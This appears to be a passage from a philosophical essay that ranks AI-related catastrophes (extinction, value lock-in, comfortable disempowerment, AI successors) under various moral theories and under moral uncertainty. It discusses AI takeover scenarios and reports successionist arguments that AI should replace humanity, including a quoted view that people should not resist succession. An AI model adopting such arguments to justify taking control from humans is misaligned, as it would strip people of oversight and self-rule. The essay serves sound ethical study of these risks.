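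| Persuades everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children | Not bad if nobody suffers | Very bad | An improvement |

Almost everyone agrees about the violent case, so we can't learn much from it about which view a person holds. The views differ on the last case, but its condition that nobody suffers is hard to meet, because people who knew that humanity was ending might feel a despair that no ordinary disaster causes.

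On an equivalence view, a regime that made people miserable for thousands of years could easily do more harm than a quick extinction. Comfortable disempowerment would do far less than either, because nobody would have to suffer or die early.

### Contractualism

Contractualism is mainly a theory of wrongness. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and only objections that individuals could make on their own behalf count. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2020) applies this theory to four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. Finneron-Burns argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. People who never exist cannot object to anything, and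 the end of civilisation is not in itself a harm to any particular person.

An AI that killed everyone would therefore gravely wrong eight billion people, but it would wrong them no more than if a colony elsewhere survived. This largely removes the great gap that Parfit saw between the deaths of 99% and 100% of humanity.

Contractualists usually compare individual people's complaints instead of adding them up. Someone who spends a lifetime in agony has a stronger complaint than someone who dies quickly and painlessly, so causing mass suffering could be more wrong than causing extinction, even if the suffering affected fewer people.

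Value lock-in is harder to assess because it affects who is born. Handfield's *A good exit* suggests that after about a century, any policy will probably have led to a completely different set of people than would otherwise have existed. Someone born under a permanent regime could then hardly claim it had made them worse off, at least if their life was worth living, so any complaint would have to be about how the regime treats them.

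In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenge the assumption that merely possible people have no claim to be created. If they do have such claims, extinction might wrong trillions of people, and contractualism would become a further-loss view. But these claims would have to be weak, or every couple who decided against having a child would be doing something seriously wrong.

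### Projects that need a future

Extinction could harm living people even if it killed nobody, as it would if everyone became infertile tomorrow. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of the value people find in ordinary activities depends on others valuing similar things in the future. A person who has spent decades on cancer research might see little point in continuing if there would soon be no patients. James Lenman compares the prospect of imminent extinction to planning to have children and then discovering that one cannot.

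Handfield considers this the most powerful kind of reason to delay extinction, but points out that some generation must be the last, so delay passes the loss to a later generation. The two losses do not cancel out, because the later generation would not have existed without the delay and so has no matching complaint against it. This reasoning always favours carrying on, even if future lives are wretched. Handfield therefore expects that our descendants may face a tragic choice, in which their own projects give them strong reasons to continue but it would be impartially better for humanity to end.

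Allowing extinction may also wrong the dead. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard defend the Unfinished Business Account. Suppose a doctor goes far beyond the call of duty and dies testing a vaccine, reasonably expecting the sacrifice to let others achieve a greater good. On this account, others wrong the doctor if they then fail to promote that good. Finneron-Burns doubts that the account supports a duty to prevent extinction.

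If these arguments work, they also count against lock-in and disempowerment. People who died for democracy wanted their descendants to govern themselves. Their sacrifice would lose much of its point if an AI governed instead, even a kind one, while the vaccine could go on saving lives. Extinction would still usually be the greater loss on this approach because it ends nearly every project that depends on future people.

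### Conserving humanity

G. A. Cohen defended a form of conservatism in which people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something better. As Mogensen explains, Johann Frick applies a similar idea to humanity. Frick holds that humanity is valuable in itself because of its intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that the right response is to care about its survival. This would explain why many people want humanity to last without wanting as large a population as possible.

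On this view, extinction is a loss even if everyone dies peacefully of old age. But if humanity is valuable because of its capacities, people would have much less reason to conserve a disempowered species that had lost them. The question is difficult partly because philosophers disagree about what "humanity" means, as Finneron-Burns notes in *'Humanity'*.

Mogensen doubts that the argument supports survival as strongly as it seems. Cohen's attitude is appropriate only toward things that are valuable on the whole, and humanity may not be. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Someone who wants to conserve species and ecosystems must also consider that extinction rates among mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians over the past 500 years are at least as high as those that produced the five great mass extinctions.

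If the future contained so much suffering that the total view favoured extinction, that would be strong evidence that humanity was not valuable on the whole. Conservatism can therefore explain why extinction is worse than a comfortable future without power, but it gives little reason to think extinction is worse than mass suffering.

### Perfectionism

Perfectionists value excellence in science, art, politics or sport for its own sake. In Thomas Hurka's version, the good consists in fully developing the capacities central to human nature. Excellence differs from welfare, and a person might sacrifice one for the other. Mogensen gives the example of Achilles, who must choose between a short, glorious life at Troy and a long, contented one at home.

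Many people think that losing a utopian future would be terrible and losing a dystopian one would not. Adding up happiness cannot explain this judgement, because a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia, as Owen Clifton points out in an abstract published by Queen's University. A concern with rational activity could explain it. Clifton asks whether the value of rational activity also explains why extinction is bad.

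Lock-in that prevented new discoveries and new art could rival extinction for a perfectionist, since achievement would end either way. The ranking depends on how achievements combine over time. Suppose humanity has had 100 generations that each scored 10 for achievement. It now faces either extinction or 100 more generations that each score 2:

| Way of combining scores | Extinction now | Stagnant lock-in | Better outcome |
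|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,200 | Lock-in |
| Average | 10 | 6 | Extinction |
| Highest | 10 | 10 | Neither |

Hurka argues that averaging, or something close to it, is a more plausible way to value achievement than adding. Mogensen gives the example of Francis Ford Coppola, whose career would arguably have been a greater achievement if it had ended after *Apocalypse Now* in 1979, even though his later films have merit. Parfit, by contrast, seems to have judged histories by their highest achievements.

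If averaging is right, comfortable disempowerment could also be worse than extinction, because people who have everything provided may stop attempting anything difficult. But averaging could count against a long future of self-rule too. Hurka discusses a principle that the first ascent of a mountain or the first proof of a theorem is worth the most, and each repetition is worth less than the last. On that principle, the average will eventually fall unless there are enough new things to achieve.

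Perfectionism accounts poorly for mass suffering, because nobody can develop their capacities to a negative degree. A miserable civilisation with magnificent art could rank very high, so the theory needs to be combined with some account of welfare. It also accounts poorly for changes in human nature. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, generations of comfort have turned some of humanity's descendants into the feeble-minded Eloi. If the Eloi fully develop the few capacities they have, Hurka's theory implies that nothing has gone wrong. The same would be true if an AI bred humans to be docile.

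### Equality and justice

Concern for equality can lead to an argument for extinction. If every unequal pair of people makes things worse, then each new generation adds to the inequality. Mogensen compares a population of two people, one at welfare 10 and one at 20, with a population of 1,000, one at 10 and 999 at 20. The gaps between pairs add up to 10 in the small population and 9,990 in the large one, so the large one is worse in terms of equality.

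The Gini coefficient, a standard measure that adjusts for population size and average welfare, gives the opposite result. A view that counts equal pairs as good and unequal pairs as bad can do the same, because the large population has 498,501 equal pairs and only 999 unequal ones. The argument for extinction therefore depends on a particular way of measuring inequality.

Mogensen suggests that justice may raise a similar problem. If justice matters only as the absence of injustice, a world without people is perfectly just. But respecting rights need not mean minimising violations. Most people think of rights as limits on what anyone may do to others. Killing everyone to prevent future injustice would violate every living person's right to life, so someone who cares about rights can condemn the killing even if no injustice would follow it.

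### Comfortable disempowerment as domination

Republican political theory, which has no connection with the American party, defines freedom as the absence of domination. It offers the clearest argument that comfortable disempowerment could be a catastrophe for people who live well:

1. One agent dominates another if it has the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never uses that power.
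2. Such power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it share effective control over whoever holds it.
3. Under permanent disempowerment, AI systems could override human choices, and humans could never effectively contest their decisions or remove them.
4. The AI systems would therefore dominate everyone, however well they treated them.
5. Domination is a grave loss in itself, apart from its effects on welfare.
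6. A grave loss to everyone in every later generation is a catastrophe.

The first two premises come from Philip Pettit. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies Pettit's test to a superintelligent ruler and finds that even a perfectly benevolent one would dominate citizens who could not effectively contest its decisions. The third premise largely follows from the definition of permanent disempowerment, so most of the dispute concerns the last two premises.

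*Digital Domination* (2025) uses two examples to distinguish domination from interference. A master can control a slave without ever interfering, because a slave who expects interference will arrange his life to suit the master. A passenger who takes someone else's favourite seat on the Metro may interfere with her plans, but does not dominate her or do her an injustice.

Losing collective self-rule would be a further loss, even if people kept much of their private freedom. An AI might let them choose their own work, friends and beliefs but make every decision about laws, borders and the settlement of space. Rost draws on Andreas Follesdal's argument that self-government has value even where a higher authority would be more efficient.

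This argument groups the outcomes differently than theories of welfare do. A permanent dictatorship is a form of domination even if the ruler has designed its subjects to be content, so it belongs with disempowerment rather than with futures that have the same level of welfare. Extinction is harder to place, because killing everyone is an extreme form of interference but leaves nobody to dominate. Someone who only wanted to minimise domination would have to prefer an empty world. More plausibly, freedom matters for people who exist, in which case comfortable disempowerment can be much worse than self-government without being worse than extinction.

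### A benevolent ruler

The obvious objection is that a ruler who serves everyone's interests wrongs nobody. Suppose an AI governs fairly, never lies and will never change. People are healthy and prosperous, and the AI interferes with them no more than a good democratic government would. It is hard to see who would have a complaint. The objector can add that unchecked power is dangerous in human hands because human rulers are selfish and unreliable, and that this AI is neither.

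Two theories of authority seem to support the objection. Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They don't have to understand its reasoning, much as a patient can sensibly follow a doctor's advice without knowing medicine. Fiduciary theory treats the ruler as a kind of trustee, whose authority rests on a duty to act in people's interests even if they did not choose the ruler.

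But Rost points out that Raz's theory requires that people can independently judge how well the authority performs, and that fiduciary theory requires that they can revoke the arrangement. Permanent disempowerment rules out revocation by definition, so an AI that humans could dismiss might rule legitimately but would not have permanently disempowered them.

Other philosophers deny that good results give anyone a right to rule, an assumption David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy". Thomas Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can recognise. Even if a vastly more capable AI ruler treated humans fairly, they might be unable to tell.

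The objector can stipulate that people do know this. The remaining disagreement is about power itself. Suppose everyone lives exactly the same life in two worlds, but in one of them people can switch off the AI and never do. If the worlds are equally good, domination matters only as a warning of other harms. If the world with the switch is better, domination is bad in itself, but it must be very bad for permanent domination to count as a catastrophe. The republican argument does not establish how bad it is. It makes a strong case that comfortable disempowerment lacks something valuable, but a much weaker case that the loss is comparable to the death of everyone.

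The case of the benevolent ruler also shows why the wrongness of an act should be judged separately from how bad its outcome is. Even if the outcome were no worse than self-government, imposing the ruler by force would wrong the people who refused. A free vote to hand over power would avoid that objection for those who agreed, but they could not consent on behalf of later generations, who would have no way to undo the decision.

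### Permanent totalitarianism and the chance of recovery

Under totalitarian rule, people could lose control of the future and also suffer greatly. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that a perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or worse. The profile draws on the economist Bryan Caplan, whose chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) describes how totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. The usual argument for ranking extinction as worse is that survivors of a dystopia have some chance of recovery.

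A simple calculation shows how much depends on permanence. Count extinction as zero. Suppose a regime makes life worse than nothing, at a cost of *b* per century for *T* centuries. Afterwards, humanity either dies out or, with probability *p*, recovers and enjoys a future worth *g* per century for *R* centuries. On the total view, the regime is better than extinction if:

*p* × *g* × *R* > *b* × *T*

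If humanity could last a million years, and a century under the regime is as bad as a century of recovery is good, then a thousand-year regime is better than extinction when the chance of recovery is above about 0.1%. If the regime is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 1%. At the original level of badness, even certain recovery only offsets the misery of a regime that lasts half a million years, and a regime that never ends is worse than extinction. People who disagree about totalitarianism may therefore have the same values but different expectations about how long the regime would last (*T*) and how likely recovery is (*p*). But if life under the regime is worth living, the total view ranks it above extinction no matter how long it lasts.

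Caplan argues that past totalitarian regimes could have lasted much longer than they did. Nazi rule ended only because of military defeat. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their governments were most secure while millions of people were starving. Their successors relaxed the system, partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime can close its borders to keep out such influences, but it then falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to fall behind, and its officials would have no better society to compare with their own.

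An AI that enforced a fixed constitution, as in Forethought's scenario, would also solve the problem of succession because, as 80,000 Hours notes in a later version of its profile, AI systems do not die. Historical evidence cannot settle how stable such a regime would be. As Caplan acknowledges, there are few cases to learn from, and the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as a single observation.

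In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours describes this as a 5% risk of *perpetual* totalitarianism and thinks that risk is much lower, because most long-lasting regimes would eventually end. The estimates don't conflict, because a regime can last a thousand years without being permanent. A thousand years of tyranny would be horrifying, but in the example above even a small chance of recovery would make it better than extinction.

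The condition in which a regime leaves humanity also matters. Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, argues that a dystopia that eventually ends can still be an existential catastrophe if humanity is by then much more likely to collapse than to flourish. If it leaves humanity's prospects intact, Ord calls it a dark age. Totalitarian rule could damage those prospects. Caplan observes that officials in such regimes are afraid to report bad news, which makes disasters harder to foresee, although the regimes can be effective against threats they take seriously.

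Recovery makes less difference to how wrong it would be to establish the regime, because people who spend their whole lives under it have much the same complaint whether or not their distant descendants are free.

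## Whether AI successors make extinction less bad

The worked example assumed that humanity would have no successors after extinction. If AI kills everyone, this may well be false, because the AI could build its own civilisation. How bad extinction would be then depends largely on whether the successors feel anything and, if so, how well their lives go.

### Successors who flourish, suffer or feel nothing

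Suppose that an AI kills all 8 billion people and then creates 1,000 billion sentient AI minds that live at +10. Their lives are as good as human lives in the good future, with the same 1 unit of suffering each. Alternatively, the minds could live at −10, with 12 units of suffering each, or the AI could build only machines that feel nothing. The scores below use the same units as before:

| What follows human extinction | Total | Average | Critical level | Asymmetry | Negative utilitarianism |
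|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or machines that feel nothing | −12 | 2.88 | −12 | −12 | −8 |
| AI minds that flourish | +9,988 | 9.35 | +6,988 | −12 | −1,008 |
| AI minds that suffer | −10,012 | −8.83 | −13,012 | −10,012 | −12,008 |
| *For comparison: the good human future* | +10,000 | 9.36 | +7,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

On the total view, flourishing successors move extinction from fifth place to second, just behind the good future. The average and critical-level views also put it second. All three views count welfare equally regardless of whose it is, so the deaths of 8 billion people cancel only about 0.1% of the successors' welfare.

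Under the asymmetry, happy successors add no value, so extinction is as bad as if it left the planet empty. Extinction also remains a disaster for anyone who values human continuity or cares mainly about people alive today, who die either way. Successors who suffer get the lowest score in every column, lower than severe mass suffering in the original example.

AI successors can change the ranking without being especially happy. On the total view, 1,000 billion AI lives at +0.82 are better than comfortable disempowerment, and the same number at just over +2 are better than lock-in.

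Machines that feel nothing score the same as an empty planet only if we leave them out of the population. Counting them as 1,000 billion lives at zero welfare would reduce the average to 0.26 and the critical-level score to −3,012. Counting them this way would be a mistake, because unfeeling machines have no welfare, and a score of zero is for lives whose good and bad parts balance.

Someone who cares about humanity's legacy might still prefer unfeeling successors to nothing. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, includes the idea that machines could carry that legacy beyond Earth. But unfeeling successors could also be worse than a pandemic that killed every human. After a pandemic, another species could develop a civilisation on Earth, and distant stars would remain available to any aliens who could reach them. An expanding machine civilisation could take both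 the Earth and those stars.

### The case for replacement

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can create artificial beings with much better lives. The paper assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness. It also assumes that they will find it fairly easy to leave out the faults of human nature, such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires.

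Shiller then argues that if people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, they should, even if this changes who will exist. Many people already accept that it is wrong to greatly harm future generations for a small gain now. For example, contributing heavily to global warming for profit seems wrong even if the people who suffer from it would not otherwise have been born. But if it makes no particular person worse off, the wrong must lie in choosing a future with lower welfare over one with higher welfare, and refusing to make a great improvement that requires little sacrifice is wrong for the same reason.

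The Earth's land, energy and materials are finite, and Shiller thinks artificial beings could use them to produce better lives than humans can. If so, it would be good to let them replace humanity. The argument does not require the total view, because it compares the quality of lives and not just their number.

Shiller claims that replacing humanity with artificial descendants would be the "good and decent thing" to do, but does not claim that it is a duty. Nor does Shiller defend killing anyone or forcing the change on people who object. Humanity could end through generational replacement or shrink gradually, and the last people would have their artificial descendants for company. Shiller's argument therefore does not support an AI takeover that killed everyone, even if the successors flourished.

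One objection is that people could improve themselves instead. Shiller replies that starting afresh would probably be easier than repairing human bodies and minds, and that even perfected humans would need food and space. Another objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller answers that designers could create a much wider variety of artificial beings and keep a few small human communities. If those communities survived, the outcome would not be extinction, but it would be permanent disempowerment if humans had no say in the future.

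*Eigenism* (2026) tests the case for replacement with a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, comparing human civilisation with a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. In the worked example, a welfare level of +0.11 per life would be enough for the AIs to score higher than the good future on the total view. With a critical level of 3, the same AIs would score about −289,000.

*Eigenism* avoids replacement by giving more moral weight to individuals who bring something irreplaceable to a community, so mass copying adds relatively little. It draws on the Shapley value, a method from game theory that credits each member of a group with the average difference that member makes. This is a good answer to a future of near-identical copies, but it is less effective against the varied society Shiller has in mind, whose members might contribute a great deal to one another.

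Similar ideas now have supporters outside academic philosophy. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), such ideas have gradually gained support, though some proponents explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who calls succession inevitable and thinks people should not resist it. But even if succession were inevitable and resistance futile, the outcome could still be bad.

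### Which unaligned AIs would be good successors

Shiller's successors are good because people design them to be. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asks whether an unaligned AI, one that is not trying to do what humans want, would ever be a good successor. He counts an AI as a good successor if handing it control is better than a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. On the total view, the gamble in the worked example is worth about +9,000, so the lives of 1,000 billion successors would have to average about +9 to match it.

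Christiano separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether an AI has experiences that matter morally, and whether it wants things that would make the universe better. The long-run future depends mostly on what the AI wants. A conscious AI could deserve kind treatment and still fill the universe with something worthless, so concern for its welfare is not a reason to give it control. Christiano considers comparing AI to a corporation just as accurate as the common comparison to humanity's children. For example, an automated PepsiCo might spread through the galaxy, pursuing some strange equivalent of profit.

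He nevertheless thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In his thought experiment, people simulate the evolution of an intelligent species and then give it control of the real world. If the species developed much as humanity did, there is little reason to expect its values to be worse than ours. Other civilisations might do the same, in effect trading places instead of each risking extinction. To stop ruthless species from exploiting the arrangement, each civilisation would hand over control only to a species that would have done the same in its position.

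Christiano admits that this is an impractical way to build an AI, but the idea suggests that values can be worth passing on even if nobody has aligned them with human wishes. He roughly guessed that such successors would recover 25% of the expected value lost by building unaligned AI, though he thought further reflection could move the figure to zero or above 90%. If the loss is the gap between the good future and an empty planet, 25% gives a score of about +2,500 on the total view, which is better than lock-in. At zero the score is −12, and at 90% it is about +9,000. Even someone who accepts the total view may therefore be unsure whether to rank extinction by AI near the top or the bottom.

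Christiano still strongly prefers aligned AI to unaligned AI, even one that would probably be a good successor, because aligned AI would give people time to work out what they value before doing anything irreversible. He sees a good successor only as a fallback if alignment proves too difficult.

### Doubts about consciousness

Shiller accepts that it is reasonable to doubt whether anyone could know that an artificial mind is conscious. On the total view, this doubt reduces the expected value of replacement but does not eliminate it. If there is a 70% chance that the flourishing successors have experiences, their future has an expected value of about +7,000. The successors might also have richer experiences than humans, which would raise this value.

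If replacing humanity with AIs were a mistake, it would be permanent, and there might be nobody left to notice it. Behaviour may also be poor evidence of moral importance, because developers can train AI systems to seem sympathetic. Christiano worries that such a system could move people so much that anyone who questioned its moral importance would look like a monster. These are strong reasons against choosing replacement soon, but they don't show that a civilisation of conscious AIs would lack value.

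### Killing and partiality

Creating good successors would not excuse an AI for killing everyone. The killing wrongs its victims equally whether the AI then creates flourishing minds, miserable minds or none, even though these outcomes range from nearly the best in the example to the worst.

This objection does not apply to voluntary replacement, but one based on partiality to humanity might. Shiller compares attachment to the species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. The comparison is hasty, because people can favour their own children without thinking that other children matter less. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) considers the charge that standing in AI's way would be selfish, but concludes that humans should not give up their responsibilities.

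Partiality toward humans changes the order only if it is strong. If AI welfare counts half as much as human welfare, the flourishing successors score +4,988 on the total view and remain in second place. They fall below comfortable disempowerment only if AI welfare counts less than about 8% as much as human welfare. Someone who treats human continuity as a separate good, as the theories of conserving humanity do, can reach the same ranking without discounting AI welfare.

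Who counts as human also matters. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that some people reject replacement by AI but want the biological species to give way to posthumans, who would be transformed versions of existing people, perhaps uploaded to computers. Since the human lineage includes uploads, that future does not involve human extinction. Torres still calls the outlook pro-extinctionist because the biological species would disappear.

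Both sides try to explain away their opponents' beliefs. Shiller blames resistance to replacement on attachment to our own existence. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that ideologies that favour replacement may spread because they relieve the distress of thinking about AI risk. Either explanation could be correct without showing that the belief it explains is false.

### The odds of a good successor

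The value of successors matters less if unaligned AI is unlikely to create good lives. Most conceivable goals have little to do with anyone's welfare, so an AI with roughly random goals would probably create happy minds only by accident. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that this picture relies too heavily on the "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that converts everything into paperclips. Real unaligned systems might have less alien preferences. The essay tentatively concludes that alignment work has very uncertain and perhaps neutral value by total utilitarian standards. Its value is much clearer for people who want to preserve the species or help those now alive.

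A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* disputed part of its reasoning, but conceded that none of their own considerations made a clear and strong case that unaligned AI would be less valuable. Nobody has observed a civilisation of unaligned AIs, so the disagreement rests on different guesses about what advanced AI systems will want.

An indifferent AI could also cause suffering. Pain guides behaviour in many animals, and such an AI might build workers that feel pain if that were the most efficient way to control them. Good intentions may not prevent mistreatment either. Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that if AI systems merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity. For instance, confining an AI to protect people might wrong it.

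Suppose an unaligned AI has a 10% chance of creating the flourishing minds in the table, a 10% chance of creating the suffering ones, and an 80% chance of creating nothing that feels. On the total view, the good and bad outcomes cancel out, and the expected score is −12, the same as for an empty planet. Under the asymmetry, the expected score is −1,012. People who give suffering extra weight may have reason to consider extinction by AI much worse than other kinds of extinction.

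### How wording settles the question

During the 2025 debate week on the EA Forum, participants disagreed about whether a world run by unconscious AI counts as extinction. A footnote defined the word "our" in the debate statement in terms of intelligent life originating on Earth, but one participant wanted the definition to mention sentience or moral value. The proposed clarification counted a world with morally valuable digital minds as survival, and a world where unconscious AI replaced humans as extinction.

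Another participant objected that this built a moral judgement into the question. People who doubt there are objective facts about value might never agree on what counted as extinction. It was also unclear how to classify an AI civilisation with a small amount of moral value in one of its parts.

The three definitions give different answers:

| What follows the death of every human | Only humans count | Any intelligent system counts | Only minds that matter morally count |
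|---|---|---|---|
| AI that feels nothing | Extinction | Survival | Extinction |
| AI minds that flourish | Extinction | Survival | Survival |
| AI minds that suffer | Extinction | Survival | Survival |

Respondents can say whether good successors make extinction less bad if "extinction" means the loss of all humans, but not if it means the loss of all minds that matter morally, because a world with good successors would then not be extinct. "Morally valuable" is also ambiguous. It could describe minds whose welfare matters or minds whose lives are good, and suffering minds fit only the first description.

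The definition of extinction also affects forecasts. One participant put the chance of extinction this century well below 1%, partly because they wouldn't count it as extinction if AI survived. Another doubted that AI successors would count as life or matter morally, and put the chance at about 90% without a global moratorium on superintelligence. They also disagreed about how dangerous AI is, so the definition explains only part of the gap.

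*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience and told participants to consider only minds with roughly a human's capacity for welfare or more. These restrictions make the forecasts easier to compare, but they exclude successors without subjective experience and vast populations of minds with very little capacity for welfare. Forecasts of how many digital minds will exist also don't show whether experts would accept them as a replacement for humanity.

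A recent American poll came close to asking about replacement. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 adults about futures that AI companies regard as successes. Among respondents, 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. These answers show resistance to giving AI control, but people survive in these scenarios, so a respondent could still think that human extinction would be less bad if flourishing AI minds remained.

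## Ranking under moral uncertainty and aversion to risk

Someone who finds both the total view and the average view plausible gets opposite rankings of lock-in and extinction from them. People who have to act before philosophers settle the dispute need a way to combine the conflicting rankings into one.

The simplest approach is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true. But if there are many theories, even the favourite may be improbable. Greaves and Ord point out that someone whose favourite has only a 10% chance of being right could choose an option that they are 90% sure is much worse. The approach also depends on how people count theories. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a person who has 2% confidence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 slightly different versions of prioritarianism. Utilitarianism is the favourite, although the person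 is 98% sure it is false.

### Expected moral value

The leading alternative treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts. The expected moral value of an outcome *A* is its average value across theories, weighted by how likely each theory is to be true:

*EMV*(*A*) = Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* × *V<sub>i</sub>*(*A*)

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the person's credence in theory *i* (their confidence in it, from 0 to 1), and *V<sub>i</sub>*(*A*) is the value of outcome *A* according to that theory. The size of the gaps in value between outcomes therefore matters as well as their order. If *A* is slightly better than *B* according to theories with 60% of the person's credence, but far worse according to the rest, *B* can have the higher expected value.

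MacAskill and colleagues defend the comparison between moral and factual uncertainty using the case of Sophie, who is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether this is because she doesn't know what chickens experience or because she doesn't know which experiences make something a person. It would be strange if she had to work out which it was before deciding whether to eat chicken.

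### How population size decides the result

In the worked example, lock-in gives 1,000 billion people lives at +2. The table shows lock-in's score minus extinction's as that population grows, with the total view in billions of units:

| People under the regime | Gap on the total view | Gap on the average view |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 billion | +2,012 | −0.79 |
| 10,000 billion | +20,012 | −0.87 |
| 100,000 billion | +200,012 | −0.88 |

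Each tenfold increase multiplies the gap on the total view by about ten. On the average view the gap hardly changes, because average welfare under lock-in can't fall below 2, however many people live at that level.

To combine the columns, we need an exchange rate. One natural choice is to assume that both theories give equal importance to raising the lives of all 100 billion past and present people by one unit each. This change adds 100 billion to total welfare and 1 to the average, so one point of average welfare is worth 100 in the total column.

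For someone with 99% credence in the average view and 1% in the total view, lock-in's expected moral value is 58 below extinction's if 1,000 billion people live under the regime, and 114 above it if 10,000 billion do. The larger population reverses the ranking even though the person is still almost certain that the average view is correct.

Greaves and Ord show that this happens quite generally. In their main case, society can make present people slightly better off at the cost of a higher risk of extinction. As the possible future population grows, the loss on the total view grows without limit, while the gain on the average view, variable value views and person-affecting views stays below a fixed limit. If the population is large enough, any nonzero credence in the total view therefore decides the choice. The exchange rate affects only how large the population has to be, as long as the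 rate does not change with population size.

They also estimate whether real populations are large enough. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion new people each century, and present people could reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare. The total view favours this sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it, if both give the same weight to the welfare of people already alive. The sacrifice is then worthwhile for anyone whose credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting view.

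A theory can avoid this effect only if its preference for the riskier option also grows without limit. Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious theory meets this condition, apart from critical-level views. But their list of theories omits negative utilitarianism, which does meet it. In the worked example, each life under lock-in contains 4 units of suffering, so multiplying the population by ten changes the negative utilitarian score from −4,000 to −40,000. If a unit of suffering counts the same as a unit of welfare on the total view, someone who splits their credence between the two theories ranks lock-in below extinction when they give negative utilitarianism more than about a third. A larger population hardly changes that threshold.

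Greaves and Ord also set aside theories on which some outcomes are incomparable, so their result doesn't apply to critical-range theories or to the version of the procreation asymmetry that Mogensen defends.

### The effective critical level

Critical-level views are an exception because they also add up a fixed amount for every life. Someone who divides their credence among several of them, including the total view, ranks outcomes as if they were certain of a single critical level, the average of the levels weighted by credence. Greaves and Ord call this the effective critical-level view, and strictly speaking, this is the view that prevails in large populations.

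Suppose someone has credence *p* in a critical level of 3 and puts the rest in the total view, where the level is 0. The effective critical level is 3*p*, and lock-in's score is:

1,000 × (2 − 3*p*)

Extinction scores −12, so lock-in ranks higher only if *p*, the credence in the critical-level view, is below about two thirds. At 50%, each life under the regime adds 0.5 and lock-in scores +500. At 80%, each life subtracts 0.4 and lock-in scores −400. A population ten times larger would make these scores +5,000 and −4,000. Greaves and Ord's result therefore shows that a larger population makes the choice more important, but not which outcome is better.

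Greaves and Ord think people who settled space or survived the present risks would probably have lives well above any plausible effective level. The lives in the worked example's good future, at +10, do count in its favour whatever *p* is. But Greaves and Ord acknowledge that mediocre lives could reverse the conclusion. A locked-in regime could easily produce such lives.

Moral uncertainty also tends to make the future look worse than it does on the total view alone. Mogensen knows of no plausible additive theory with a negative critical level, so giving some credence to other levels can only raise the effective level above zero. Similarly, some theories treat inequality as bad in itself and others treat it as neutral, but none treats it as good. The average view could make the future look better if the universe contains enough miserable lives to make that view's effective level negative.

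### Theories without a common scale

Everything so far depends on being able to compare the sizes of gaps across theories. Other exchange rates seem just as reasonable as the 100 used above. MacAskill and colleagues consider setting the rate so that changes in a world with one inhabitant matter equally on the total and average views. The total view then determines the answer to almost every real question about population. If the two views are instead matched in a world of 10<sup>100</sup> people, the average view determines almost every answer.

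Even theories that agree about many cases may not share a unit of value. Suppose a utilitarian values a life by its length in years, a prioritarian values it by the square root of its length, and a drug would give someone nine more years. The utilitarian value rises by 9 whatever the patient's age, but the prioritarian value rises by 1 (from 4 to 5) for a 16-year-old and by only about 0.54 for a 64-year-old. An exchange rate that makes the drug equally important on both theories for the younger patient therefore does not do so for the older one.

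Some philosophers conclude that such comparisons are meaningless, in which case nobody can calculate expected moral value across these theories. Others hold that each person may choose a scale, much as some statisticians think people may start from different prior probabilities. Two people could then agree on every fact and have the same credence in every theory, but still disagree about whether lock-in is worse than extinction.

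### Domination by extreme theories

Another objection is that expected moral value gives too much influence to theories the person thinks are almost certainly false. With a credence of only one in 10,000 in the total view, and the same exchange rate as before, a locked-in population of about 440 trillion is enough to put lock-in above extinction.

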